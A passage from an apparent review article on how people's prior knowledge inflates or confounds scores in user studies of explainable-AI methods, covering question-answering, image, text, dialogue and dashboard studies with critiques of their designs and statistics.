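With the good model, the two rates in each row are almost the same, because the model's answer was usually the true one. We therefore can't tell from a high score whether someone predicted the model or just answered the question. With the odd model, the rates differ. People without explanations gave the true answer three times as often as the model's, even though they had been seeing its strange answers throughout. The two methods also switched rank, with integrated gradients ahead by 5 points on the good model and behind by 11 on the odd one. González and colleagues report that the 11-point gap is statistically significant but don't report this for the 5-point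 gap.

People without explanations found the true answer less than half the time, which is surprisingly low given that the answers were in the passages. Integrated gradients raised that figure to 88 percent with the good model, so the highlights must have helped people find the answer as well as understand the model. The researchers had computed the highlights for the start and end of the model's answer, so the answer was probably often among the ten highlighted words. They knew of this danger and expected that fixing the number of highlighted words would control it, but choosing among ten words is much easier than searching a whole passage.

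The change in ranking also depends on leaving out the first 15 questions as practice. Over all 35 questions, plain gradients were ahead by 82 to 71 percent on the good model and 64 to 34 percent on the odd one. If every answer counts equally, these averages imply that people with integrated gradients matched the odd model on about 2 percent of the first 15 questions and 58 percent of the rest. People with plain gradients matched it on about 57 percent of the first 15. González and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients take longer to learn. They also seem to have chosen the cut-off after noticing that accuracy rose at about that point, which makes the 5-point lead on the good model less convincing.

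### How much one strange rule can show

González and colleagues argue that researchers may pick the wrong explanation method if they test only models whose behavior matches common sense. Their result shows that this can happen, but the odd model did more than depart further from people's expectations than the good one. It was also a different network performing a different task, and integrated gradients might simply describe it less well.

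In another part of the experiment, the researchers kept the good model but added misleading sentences to the passages, of a kind that fools models but not people. The model's performance fell, and prior knowledge became a worse guide to its answers. Integrated gradients were still slightly ahead of plain gradients, by 52 to 49 percent, so the evidence for a reversal comes entirely from the last-word rule. People with plain gradients relied more on their own reading, giving the true answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those with integrated gradients.

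That rule is also unusually easy to show with highlights, because the same word can be highlighted in both the question and the passage. A model that favoured whichever date came first would be just as surprising, but ten highlighted words might not make its rule obvious. Another method could easily work better for a different rule. The experiment is a good reason not to assume that a ranking of methods obtained with a sensible model will hold for a strange one, but it doesn't show which method to use when a model behaves strangely.

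Some models behave strangely without being designed to. *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018) studied a model called Vicki, which answered questions about pictures. Vicki often relied on the first few words of a question and tended to answer "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture showed. Each of the 280 participants saw one question paired with 100 pictures. Some predicted whether Vicki would answer correctly, while others predicted its exact answer, often for pictures that had nothing to do with the question. Those who predicted the exact answer were right 21 percent of the time if they had never seen Vicki's answers, and 51 percent if they had first received feedback on 50 pictures. Heat maps and displays of the model's confidence made no significant difference, with or without feedback. When the researchers tried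 the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see patterns in the explanations that weren't there.

People learned Vicki's habits from feedback alone, but González and colleagues' participants never worked out the last-word rule that way. This is probably because Vicki was asked the same question repeatedly. Someone who sees "no" to the same question twenty times will expect it again, whereas the last-word rule produces a different answer each time. Explanations can help more when people can't discover a model's habits from examples, so how useful they appear depends partly on which odd model a study uses.

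### Picking the better of two models

González and colleagues also showed 48 people highlights from two models for the same question and asked which model would perform better in practice. When the choice was between the good model and the odd one, people chose correctly 95 percent of the time with integrated gradients and 89 percent with plain gradients, a difference that was not significant. The researchers then replaced the odd model with a smaller version of BERT that had learned to answer questions normally but scored about 20 points lower than the good model. People with plain gradients still chose correctly 85 percent of the time, but accuracy with integrated gradients fell to 52 percent, which is about chance.

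A test that compares a sensible model with an absurd one can clearly miss a large difference between explanation methods. The harder comparison may not have stopped people from using prior knowledge, though. They explained some of their choices by saying that one model was right and the other wrong, which they could judge only from their own reading of the passage. About half of the comments on integrated gradients complained about irrelevant highlighted words, compared with about 15 percent for plain gradients. People were judging the models by whether the highlights made sense to them. González and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients may have been the more faithful method and that an engineer might have made better use of it.

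### Balancing the test items

Instead of looking for a strange model, researchers can show an ordinary model's mistakes more often. When the model is right on half of the test items, the prior-only formula gives 50 percent, however much a participant knows. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (2019) used sets of 100 texts of which the models had misclassified half. Hase and Bansal combined this balancing with three other precautions:

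- They never showed an explanation of the item that participants had to predict. LIME's explanations, for example, include an estimate of the model's output, which would have given the answer away.
- They measured how well each participant did after studying the same examples without explanations.
- They made participants answer every question, because a method whose rules cover only a few cases looks better if people can skip the rest.

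Hase and Bansal compared LIME with four other methods, using forward and counterfactual simulation tests. The 32 undergraduates worked with film reviews or income records, and some took the test twice with different material. In the counterfactual test, participants knew the original input's true label and the model's prediction for it, and the edit to the input changed that prediction half the time. Anchor states a condition, such as the presence of a word, under which the prediction will almost certainly stay the same. The prototype method shows a similar case, the decision boundary method shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction, and the composite method combines all of these. The table gives the average score before explanations and the change after them, in percentage points, first by type of data and then by type of test.

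| | Film reviews | Income | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only two of the 20 changes are statistically significant: LIME's on income (*p* = 0.014) and the prototype method's in the counterfactual test (*p* = 0.032). With 20 comparisons, chance would produce about one significant result. No method clearly helped with the film reviews, but those estimates are uncertain by about 9 to 13 points in either direction, so the study could have missed a useful effect. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would answer correctly.

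One film review shows how an explanation can correct an expectation based on prior knowledge. The model classified "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive, which few readers would. An edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers", and the model still classified it as positive. LIME indicated that "funny" and "moment" outweighed "sucks", and the prototype method pointed to another review with a similar "but". Among people given one of these two methods, three of six answers were correct before the explanations and five of six afterwards. Hase and Bansal chose this example to illustrate success, so it can't show how often explanations work this way.

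Participants always answered the questions without explanations first and then answered them again with explanations, so some of the gains could come from practice. A group that went through everything twice without explanations would have shown how much. On the film reviews, the average change across the five methods was under two points, so practice can't have helped much there unless the explanations hurt performance.

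González and colleagues also object that people can't learn enough from a few explained examples to predict a model unaided, and that they will then fall back on their beliefs, especially if the model performs well. They do not mention that Hase and Bansal had balanced the items, which removes most of the benefit of relying on those beliefs. The worry about learning is still reasonable, since some of the undergraduates found it hard to remember what they had studied. Hase and Bansal explained only the earlier examples, which participants may forget, while González and colleagues showed explanations on the test items, where they may reveal the answer.

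### Huskies, wolves and foxes

Colin and colleagues, in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, reduced the memory problem by hiding the explanations during the test but letting participants look back at the examples they had just studied. They recruited 1,150 people through Mechanical Turk for three image tasks and analysed the 723 who passed the attention and comprehension checks. Each person studied five images with the classifier's predictions, predicted its output for seven new ones, and repeated this twice with other images. Separate groups of about 30 saw no explanations, heat maps from one of six attribution methods, or a map unrelated to the classifier. The researchers included the unrelated map to test whether any picture with highlights would make people pay more attention.

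In one task, the classifier had learned to tell huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass, because the researchers had trained it on a biased set of photographs. In another, a standard classifier had to distinguish red foxes from kit foxes. Colin and colleagues chose these foxes because the classifier confused them often, which made it easy to find enough mistakes. In both tasks, the classifier was right on half the images. The table shows how often people correctly predicted the classifier's output in the last of the three tests.

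| | Huskies and wolves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62.9% | 58.8% |
| Uninformative map | 61.4% | 48.5% |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 54.1% |
| Occlusion | 78.1% | 55.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 61.4% |
| Plain gradients | 73.3% | 58.2% |
| Integrated gradients | 73.2% | 58.3% |
| Gradient times input | 67.9% | 62.6% |

Over the three tests, Grad-CAM, Occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved people's predictions for huskies and wolves. This is evidence that people can use a few explained examples to learn a rule that contradicts their expectations, and then apply it without further help. This rule is easier to learn than most, because a heat map that covers the snow and misses the animal makes it almost obvious.

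None of the explanations helped participants in the fox task. Colin and colleagues suggest that this is because a heat map shows which parts of an image influenced the classifier, but not which properties of those parts mattered. If the map highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, people still don't know whether the classifier responds to their length, width or colour. Consistent with this, the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike in the fox task than in the other tasks. In *Sparks of Explainability*, Fel (2024), a member of the team, later concluded that attribution methods are good enough to find biases in simple settings but ineffective in complex ones.

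### People can guess typical mistakes

In the study by Colin and colleagues, the groups without explanations scored between 56 and 66 percent on the animals, even though the items were balanced. They may have learned something from the examples, but they may also have made the same mistakes as the classifier or guessed which mistakes it would make.

The experiment by Yang and colleagues with real and generic labels gives a cleaner estimate, because its control group saw no explanations, no examples and no feedback. These 76 people predicted the classifier's label for 85.3 percent of the images it got right and 32.5 percent of those it got wrong. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, the two figures would add up to 100, since people who are right 85 percent of the time would choose the wrong label 15 percent of the time. They add up to almost 118. On a balanced set of these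 images, people would score

(85.3 + 32.5) / 2 = 58.9 percent

from prior knowledge alone. That is close to what Colin and colleagues' participants achieved on the foxes without explanations.

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, used only images the classifier had mislabeled. They told people the true label and had them choose the classifier's wrong label from five options. They assumed that people would have to think about how the network works to do this. But even without explanations, people chose correctly 81 percent of the time in one experiment and 73 percent in another, when guessing would give 20 percent. The other four options were random labels from a list of 1,000, while a classifier's wrong label usually has something in common with the picture, so people can often find it by choosing the label that fits the picture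 best.

Saliency maps lowered these scores to 73 and 63 percent. Without the maps, people were best at guessing mistakes between similar-looking objects, and on these the maps lowered scores by 16 points in the first experiment and 18 in the second. The maps may have distracted people from guesses that already worked. Part of the problem is that people's prior knowledge left the maps so little to add. A researcher who ignored the high baseline might miss this and conclude only that the maps are bad explanations.

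People can guess a classifier's answer even for images that look meaningless. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (Zhou and Firestone, 2018), 200 people saw abstract patterns that an algorithm had generated to fool a classifier into labeling them as familiar objects. Given the classifier's label and a random alternative, they picked the classifier's label 74 percent of the time. Another group was told nothing about machines and chose which of 48 labels fitted each pattern best. Ninety percent agreed with the classifier more often than chance. To predict the label "bagel" for an orange-yellow blob, a person only needs to think it looks like a bagel.

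Some people also know from experience how models fail. In *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), which also studied Vicki, a researcher who specialised in this type of model predicted its failures with 80 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for a computer vision researcher from another area. Neither received feedback. The comparison involves only two people, but it suggests that computer science students and crowd workers may have different prior-only scores.

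A researcher could deal with shared mistakes by balancing the items on people's guesses instead of the correct answers. A pilot group would first predict the model's output without explanations or feedback, and the researcher would then choose items on which the group matches the model half the time. This would account for people knowing the right answer and for people anticipating a typical mistake. A small pilot group will match or miss the model's output on some items by luck, so the researcher would have to check the balance on new participants.

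### What balancing does to the average

Hase and Bansal's models were right on about 81 percent of film reviews and 83 percent of income records, but the researchers balanced the examples so that participants saw the models fail half the time. Someone who learns about a model from such examples will expect many more mistakes than it makes. The researchers did explain the balancing to the participants, who were undergraduates, and checked that they understood it.

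The mix also affects the verdict on the explanations, as it did in the experiment with 89 photographs. In the 2021 experiment by Yang and colleagues, people with example images and saliency maps were 11.4 points better than the control group at predicting the classifier's mistakes and 6.4 points worse at predicting its correct answers. If *a* is the share of images the classifier gets right, the average effect is

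11.4(1 − *a*) − 6.4*a*.

On a balanced test, this is a gain of 2.5 points. The gain falls to zero when the classifier is right 64 percent of the time and becomes a loss of 4.6 points at 90 percent. Which average is appropriate depends on the purpose. Someone checking a model for errors will care mostly about the 11.4-point gain, while someone who needs to predict its usual behavior will care more about the 6.4-point loss. Separate scores for the model's correct and incorrect answers let readers calculate the average for any accuracy.

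### Fake hotel reviews

In the prior-only formula, the model's accuracy *a* and the participant's accuracy *h* are interchangeable. Researchers can set *a* to one half by balancing the items, or they can bring *h* close to one half by choosing a task at which people barely do better than guessing. Arora and colleagues, in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, took the second route with hotel reviews, half of them genuine and half fake. People can tell which is which only about 60 percent of the time. The BERT model in the study was right 89.8 percent of the time and a simpler linear model 87.8 percent. For BERT, the formula gives an expected prior-only score of

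0.898 × 0.6 + 0.102 × 0.4 ≈ 58 percent,

and people without explanations in fact scored 57.1 percent.

The 173 participants first guessed whether the model had classified a review as genuine or fake. They then had three minutes to edit the review to lower the model's confidence in its prediction, without changing the writer's opinion of the hotel. They could turn "My husband and I" into "We", for example, but not add a complaint about the staff. The model's output changed as they typed, and the average participant saw its predictions for about 225 versions of the reviews. During the 20 training reviews, some groups also saw highlighted words. Ten test reviews without explanations were spread among the training reviews so that participants had less to remember.

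Besides LIME and integrated gradients, Arora and colleagues tried a simpler method. They trained a linear model to imitate BERT on about 13,700 extra hotel reviews and highlighted words according to the linear model's coefficients. One group of participants also received a list of the 20 words that the linear model associated most strongly with each class.

| Model and explanation | Guessed the model's output | Confidence reduced in test (points) | Predictions reversed in test |
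|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, none | 53.1% | 5.9 | 15.0% |
| Linear, its own coefficients | 54.5% | 8.9 | 16.0% |
| BERT, none | 57.1% | 9.2 | 12.4% |
| BERT, LIME | 56.4% | 6.1 | 7.7% |
| BERT, integrated gradients | 56.6% | 10.4 | 13.6% |
| BERT, imitation's coefficients | 60.5% | 14.9 | 21.3% |
| BERT, coefficients and word list | 55.7% | 23.6 | 31.6% |

No explanation significantly improved people's guesses, but the word list helped them with the editing. In the test, when they could no longer see the list, they reduced BERT's confidence by 14 points more than people without explanations and reversed its prediction more than twice as often. The linear model's coefficients had a much smaller effect, a gain of about 3 points. Arora and colleagues describe this gain as significant at the 5 percent level, but their table of estimates marks it only at the 10 percent level and gives a range from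 −0.2 to 6.0.

People could therefore move the model's output in the right direction without being able to predict that output. This makes sense because a person who remembers a few words that BERT associates with genuine reviews can insert them, while predicting the output means weighing every word. About 18 percent of the insertions in the test contained a word from the list. Arora and colleagues recommend editing tasks because they can reveal differences between explanations that simulation scores do not show. The result also calls for caution in interpreting those differences, since memorising a list of influential words is a modest form of understanding.

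The researchers chose hotel reviews partly so that participants would have no preconceived notions. People's low accuracy at spotting fake reviews does not guarantee this, because they may still have firm ideas about what a fake review looks like. If half of these ideas are wrong, they will do about as well as people with no ideas. Such beliefs could still affect which highlights they take seriously. The difficulty of the task does prevent people from getting high scores by already knowing which reviews are fake. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) found that explanations alone improved people's accuracy only slightly when they judged the reviews themselves instead of predicting a model's output.

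When a task is this difficult, almost everyone scores near the floor. Colin and colleagues avoided this in their third task, in which 240 people learned to predict how a classifier sorted leaves from two plant families. Few crowd workers know any botany, and the researchers picked families that people can't tell apart by leaf shape, so they did not balance the items to control for prior knowledge. People without explanations still scored 70 percent after five examples and 79 percent after fifteen, which suggests that they were learning from the examples. People shown plain gradients scored 83 percent after the first five, but by the last test they were only 4 points ahead of those without explanations. The explanations mainly helped people learn faster, and a single test at the end would not have shown most of that benefit.

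## Dialogue and dashboard studies that keep the real feature names

Researchers who compare ways of presenting explanations usually keep the real feature names, even though the columns of a medical or financial table are easy to rename. They build their systems for people such as doctors and energy managers, who will see those names at work. A dashboard shows explanations as charts and tables on a set of tabs, while a dialogue system lets people ask for them in a chat. With either interface, participants can answer some questions from prior knowledge, so the results depend on which questions the researchers chose.

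### Looking up answers about diabetes

*Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel* (Slack, Krishna and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dialogue system that later researchers have often used for comparison. A language model translates each typed question into a command, and the system runs it and puts the result into a prewritten sentence. Slack and colleagues compared TalkToModel with a popular open-source dashboard, using both to explain a model that predicts diabetes from eight features, including glucose, age and body mass index (BMI).

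The participants were 45 health workers, almost all without machine learning experience, and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each person answered five multiple-choice questions with TalkToModel and five similar ones with the dashboard, in random order, and could also choose "Could not determine". The last column of the table is the product of the first two, so it counts an unanswered question as a failure.

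| | Answered | Correct when answered | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health workers, TalkToModel | 86.2% | 91.8% | 79% |
| Health workers, dashboard | 74.7% | 66.1% | 49% |
| Machine learning group, TalkToModel | 93.9% | 100.0% | 94% |
| Machine learning group, dashboard | 73.8% | 62.5% | 46% |

Slack and colleagues published the questions, which makes it possible to judge how far medical knowledge would get someone who had seen neither interface. One of the two blocks contained these five:

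| Question | What a health worker could guess |
|---|---|
| How many people does the model wrongly expect to have diabetes? | Nothing useful |
| How likely is diabetes for patient 293 if their BMI falls by five? | That the probability will drop, but not to what number |
| Where does age rank in importance for patient 188? | That age matters, but not its rank |
| Which three features matter most for people over 30 with a BMI above 35? | Probably glucose and BMI |
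| Does glucose matter more than age for patient 49? | Probably yes |

Guesses like these are unlikely to explain why the health workers did 26 points better with TalkToModel than with the dashboard. The same people used both interfaces, and the two blocks of questions were similar. If anything, prior knowledge made the gap smaller, because someone who couldn't find the right tab on the dashboard could still guess that glucose matters more than age, while someone who had received the answer from TalkToModel didn't need to guess. The health workers also did only slightly better on the dashboard than the machine learning group, who presumably knew less medicine, although the health workers' lack of technical experience may have offset any advantage from their medical knowledge.

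The "Could not determine" option discourages blind guessing, but it doesn't prevent participants from answering from prior knowledge alone. A doctor who is sure that glucose matters most will not consider that answer a guess.

Participants in this study could look up every answer in either interface, so a correct answer shows that the participant found a fact. The same person might still be unable to predict the model's output for a new patient. Nearly half of the health workers' mistakes on the dashboard came from two questions about the most important features for individual predictions. To answer them, participants had to open the right tab, select the right patient and rank the features.

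In *SimXAI*, Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much such scores depend on the search. They gave TalkToModel a newer language model for interpreting questions and writing replies, and left the diabetes model and its explanations unchanged. Thirty lay participants used both versions. Of the questions they answered, they got 59.0 percent right with the original and 92.1 percent right with the new version.

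The 59.0 percent is far below what health workers had achieved with the same system, but a difference in medical knowledge may not be the reason. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included tasks that took several turns of conversation, which the original TalkToModel handles badly. In one example, a user asks what would happen if a patient's glucose was 50, and then, "What if it was 105?" TalkToModel keeps glucose at 50, sets the BMI to 105 and predicts diabetes. A user who knows what BMI measures will find 105 implausible and suspect a mistake. Renaming the features would make the mistake much harder to notice.

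Real names also made the answers to some of Nguyen and colleagues' questions easier to guess. For instance, participants had to say what the model would predict if a feature rose to a certain value. There are only two possible predictions, and most people would expect a large rise in glucose to lead to diabetes. As in the original study, this prior knowledge helps participants with both versions of the system, so it can't easily produce a difference between them.

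### Measuring intuition before understanding

Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems*, initially used the same diabetes data in a pre-study with 80 computer science students. Some of the students searched online for the medical terms or guessed. They also struggled to remember numerical thresholds, which differed from patient to patient. Unfamiliar real names are therefore a poor way to keep domain knowledge out of an online study, because participants can look them up, which they could not usefully do with a label like "feature A".

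For the main study, Mindlin and colleagues switched to income prediction from census records. Most of the features were categories, such as occupation, and participants could concentrate on the explanations instead of the vocabulary. The change also made it easier to answer from prior knowledge, so the researchers measured that separately:

1. In the initial test, participants made predictions for a set of people without seeing the model's predictions or any explanations. Mindlin and colleagues call the score intuition.
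2. In the learning phase, participants predicted the outcome for an altered version of one of these people, then saw the model's prediction and explanations. They next made a prediction for a further variation, with the changes highlighted.
3. In the final test, they saw the people from the initial test again and predicted what the model would say, without help. This score measures model understanding.

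During the learning phase, one group chose questions from a list and read the answers in a chat window. The other group received all the answers at once in a written report. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people through Prolific and analysed data from 107 of them, of whom 53 had used the chat and 54 the report.

The groups did not differ significantly in intuition (*p* = 0.27), but the chat group had significantly better model understanding (*p* = 0.004). The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen chat user would outscore a randomly chosen report reader about 65 percent of the time in the final test. In the initial test, neither group had more than a 54 percent chance of scoring higher. The *p*-values appear to be one-sided; two-sided values would be about 0.5 and 0.008, which lead to the same conclusion.

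This makes it unlikely that the chat group did better because its members already knew more about incomes. Mindlin and colleagues criticise a 2019 study by Cheng and colleagues for lacking such a check. The study tested whether an interactive interface improved understanding but did not account for intuition, so it was unclear whether the explanations caused the improvement.

Among report readers, initial and final scores were correlated (*r* = 0.43), and many did not change their predictions after the learning phase. Mindlin and colleagues found no significant correlation among chat users. Perhaps the report readers relied more on their prior knowledge, but the researchers did not test whether the two correlations differed. Their analysis of the least successful chat users included 15 people, more than a quarter of the chat group, who had not improved at all since the initial test.

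Both groups saw the model's predictions and the same explanations, so the study compares ways of presenting explanations but doesn't test whether explanations help. A group shown only the predictions might also have learned a lot, especially since the learning-phase cases were variations of those in the final test.

Prior knowledge could also raise the scores themselves. Mindlin and colleagues balanced the test so that half the people in it had high incomes, which stops participants from doing well by always giving the same answer. But participants who can tell which people earn more can still predict most of an accurate model's outputs, a problem that Hase and Bansal's balancing prevents.

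As an attention check, the researchers added a feature called "Work Life Balance", gave it random values and always presented it as the least important feature. They excluded participants who later used it to justify their answers. But work-life balance sounds relevant to income, and some people may have cited it because they trusted their own beliefs over the explanation. The exclusion would then have removed some of the participants who relied most on prior knowledge. It would have been useful to know how many people in each group cited the feature.

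A participant's own decision can also record prior knowledge. In the first stage of *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants read 11 facts about a loan applicant and decide whether the applicant is creditworthy. This records what they think of the applicant, but researchers have to ask separately what they expect from the model, since someone may consider an applicant creditworthy and still expect the model to reject the applicant.

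### Bike rentals and a model with implausible habits

Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, wanted participants to use their prior knowledge. They chose bike rentals because people know roughly how weather, season and time of day affect cycling and might notice when a model gets these effects wrong. To produce such mistakes, they trained the model on a small random part of the data. Its average error rose from about 80 rentals to about 130, and some effects became implausible, such as higher predicted demand at high wind speeds.

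The 42 participants saw the model's predictions and plots of how each feature contributed to them. Some could also ask a chat assistant for help, while the others had written guidance. They began with 16 practice cases, half of which the model predicted well and half badly, and received feedback after each. They then estimated rentals for new cases without feedback or help. Finally, they answered two sets of eight multiple-choice questions. One set tested whether they understood the model, and the other tested whether they could identify the ranges of a feature in which it made large errors.

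| | Participants | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Average error of the estimates | 99.31 rentals | 120.56 for the model |
| Model understanding, share correct | 0.48 | 0.20 for random guessing |
| Error identification, share correct | 0.33 | 0.17 for random guessing |

The chat assistant made no significant difference to any of these results. Participants who used it had an average error of 100.73, compared with 97.87 for those with written guidance.

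Kruschel and colleagues based the correct answers to the understanding questions on the model's behaviour. The model predicts more bike rentals in strong wind, so a participant who relies on common sense will get a question about that effect wrong. González and colleagues' odd question-answering model exposed answers based only on prior knowledge in the same way, but the bike model is only partly odd. Its other effects may be sensible, in which case common sense still gives the right answers to questions about them.

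Random guessing is therefore the wrong baseline for someone who has beliefs about cycling. A participant who ignored the plots and always chose the common-sense answer would score 0.50 if the model followed common sense on four of the eight questions, slightly more than the 0.48 people actually achieved. The same participant would score zero if the model went against common sense on all eight. Kruschel and colleagues could help distinguish reliance on prior beliefs from use of the plots by reporting separate scores for questions where the model follows common sense and questions where it doesn't.

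Guessing is harder in the error questions because general knowledge about bikes alone does not reveal the correct answer, which is the range where the degraded model differs most from one trained on all the data. A participant can find that range by comparing the plot with what they know about cycling. Here prior knowledge is part of the skill the researchers want to measure. With renamed features, participants would have to find the model's weak spots from the feedback on 16 cases.

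Participants clearly beat the model (*p* < 0.001), but this result says little about the explanations. They knew something about cycling, they had learned from the feedback, and they could see the model's prediction before giving their own. They could even have beaten the model by averaging. Let *E*ₘ be the model's average error and *E*ₚ the average error of a participant's own guess. If the two errors are independent and both follow a bell curve centred on zero, the midpoint between the guess and the prediction has an average error of

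½ √(*E*ₘ² + *E*ₚ²).

With *E*ₘ = 120.56 and *E*ₚ = 158, this comes to about 99. Someone could ignore the plots, make considerably worse guesses than the model, answer with the midpoint between each guess and the model's prediction, and still do as well as the average participant. Real errors are unlikely to be fully independent, because both the person and the model will miss a sudden surge in demand, but the person's guesses would then need to be only somewhat better to achieve the same result.

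A no-explanation group with the same cases, predictions and feedback would show how much people can achieve this way. Kruschel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate domain intuition from what participants learned about the model. They plan a larger study that varies the plots, the assistance and the feedback. They also want a more realistic error rate, because showing so many bad predictions may have made participants trust the model too little.

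### Clinical names and a question about meaning

Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, studied explanations of a small decision tree that predicts heart disease from 13 features, such as age, cholesterol and resting blood pressure. Health professionals and students used a chat assistant for one patient and a dashboard for another, with the same explanation methods behind both. After identifying the feature that contributed most to the prediction, they had to say whether it was meaningful to them, a question that makes sense only with real feature names.

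A health professional who reads that blood pressure contributed most to a prediction can judge whether this makes sense for a heart patient, but could not if the interface called it "feature D". That judgement draws on what Chen and colleagues call relevance intuition, which renaming removed in their income experiment. The question of whether a contribution makes sense has no single correct answer, and Barbu and colleagues report accuracy only for questions that have one.

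The answer also depends on whether the name is accurate. Barbu and colleagues describe the feature *thal* as thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder. But in the original data its values mean normal, fixed defect and reversible defect, which are typical results of a thallium heart scan. A cardiologist would expect such a scan to help predict heart disease and might reject a model that seemed to rely on a blood disorder.

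The other five tasks were to describe the data or the model, find a patient's prediction, identify the top feature, test a change to one feature, and find another change that affects the prediction. Everyone correctly found the predictions and the effect of the single change with both interfaces. One person, asked to describe the model, named the language model behind the chat instead of the decision tree.

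The chat and the dashboard differed most clearly when participants had to name the most important feature for a patient. In the chat, four of the five participants correctly named resting blood pressure for patient 39. On the dashboard, all five answered for patient 55 with *thal*, the most important feature for the model as a whole. Barbu and colleagues conclude that the dashboard led people to confuse global importance, which covers all patients, with local importance, which concerns one. The dashboard showed charts of both side by side, while the chat answered only for the patient being asked about.

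Comments from two participants suggest another explanation, which is that at least one of them may have been reading the local chart correctly. One hesitated between thalassemia and the "average of population". The other wrote "thal = 3.0" and thought the average should be excluded as the starting point. These charts do start from the model's average prediction and then add each feature's contribution for the patient. A value such as 3.0 also belongs to a particular patient and would be out of place in a global ranking. Barbu and colleagues do not give the top local feature for patient 55, so *thal* could be the right answer to both questions.

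Whichever chart they used, the comments show that these two participants were reading the dashboard rather than answering only from medical knowledge. In general, though, a question about one patient is harder to answer from prior knowledge alone than a question about the whole model. Medical training teaches which factors usually matter in heart disease, which helps more in guessing the model's overall ranking of factors than in guessing which ones decided its prediction for patient 39.

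Real feature names do not guarantee that people can apply what they know. One participant, who worked in Estonian primary care, was used to cholesterol in millimoles per litre, while the interface used milligrams per decilitre. Such a doctor has to convert 240 mg/dL to about 6.2 mmol/L to see that it is high. Because the features kept their real names, the same participant could also point out that family doctors in Estonia do not have access to one of them, the number of major blood vessels visible in an X-ray examination.

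The sample is too small to support more than suggestions. Barbu and colleagues recruited ten people and excluded five whose answers showed signs of AI assistance or of taking part dishonestly for the money. The remaining five included a radiotherapist, a final-year medical student and students of public health and physiotherapy, who probably differed a good deal in how much they knew about heart disease. They worked online without supervision, so they could have brought in knowledge from elsewhere, as Mindlin and colleagues' students did. Barbu and colleagues ran no significance tests and present the study as a source of design ideas.

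*Explainability Assistant* (Krjutškov, Barbu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study of the same chat assistant, had only three participants, all energy specialists with 10 to 20 years of experience. They answered questions about a model that forecasts a building's electricity consumption from indoor temperature, outdoor temperature and consumption in the previous hour. They got 93 percent right with a dashboard and 100 percent with the chat, a difference of one answer out of 15. They always used the dashboard first, so they had more practice when they reached the chat.

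Most of the energy questions required an exact figure, such as the predicted consumption at a given hour, which even an expert can't know in advance. The exception was the question of which of the three features had contributed most. A specialist who expects one hour's consumption to be similar to the last would probably guess the previous hour's consumption.

### How researchers describe what participants know

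Readers could more easily judge the risk that participants answered from prior knowledge alone if researchers described that knowledge in detail. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that researchers seldom do. The survey distinguishes knowledge of the domain, of data analysis and of AI. Most studies leave out some of this information, and most of those that measure knowledge rely on participants' self-ratings. Only 12 of the 41 papers surveyed tested a system with the domain experts it was designed for, and many of the others used crowd workers.

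Ziadeh and Knoche think these gaps help explain why studies of explanations contradict one another. According to their survey, people who know a domain well rely less on explanations of individual predictions because they can often decide from the raw data. So a study with doctors and a study with crowd workers could reach opposite conclusions about the same explanation.

The interface studies mostly don't report what participants know about the subject of the model's predictions. Slack and colleagues report their participants' professions and experience with machine learning. Mindlin and colleagues had people rate their own knowledge of machine learning applications, and half rated it low or very low. Kruschel and colleagues selected people with at least a year of work experience and a job that involved making decisions, but these criteria don't show whether they cycle. Only Mindlin and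 colleagues' initial test measures how well people do from prior knowledge alone, and it doesn't show which beliefs they hold.

Ziadeh and Knoche recommend more objective indicators, such as education, job, years of experience and certificates, but admit that these may not reflect what people know. These indicators are also too general to predict an answer about a particular model. For example, a researcher who knows that someone has been a physiotherapist for ten years can infer little about whether that person expects cholesterol or blood pressure to matter more in a heart disease model. The researcher could instead ask this directly, which would take the participant only a few seconds to answer.

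## How people use familiar features when they read explanations

Asking people whether they expect cholesterol or blood pressure to matter more records their beliefs, but not how they use them when they read an explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023; a different team from the Chen and colleagues who renamed education and age) had 26 people think aloud while they read explanations with real feature names. The participants constantly used what they knew to judge whether the model made sense, and renaming the features would have prevented most of this.

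### Thinking aloud about incomes and professions

Half the participants judged whether people in 2018 US census data earned more than $50,000, using nine facts such as occupation, education and weekly working hours. The other half read online biographies and chose each person's profession from psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher and professor. Most participants were highly educated and had experience with machine learning.

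Each participant first judged 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again in a different order with a model's prediction and an explanation. For eight cases, the explanation was a feature attribution from LIME. For the other eight, it was the two most similar examples from the training data, each with the model's prediction and the true answer.

One participant, P11, disagreed with the model about a truck driver. P11 reasoned that drivers who haul private goods earn a lot because the job is tough, and concluded, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." If the interface had shown "feature E" instead of an occupation, P11 would have had no grounds to object.

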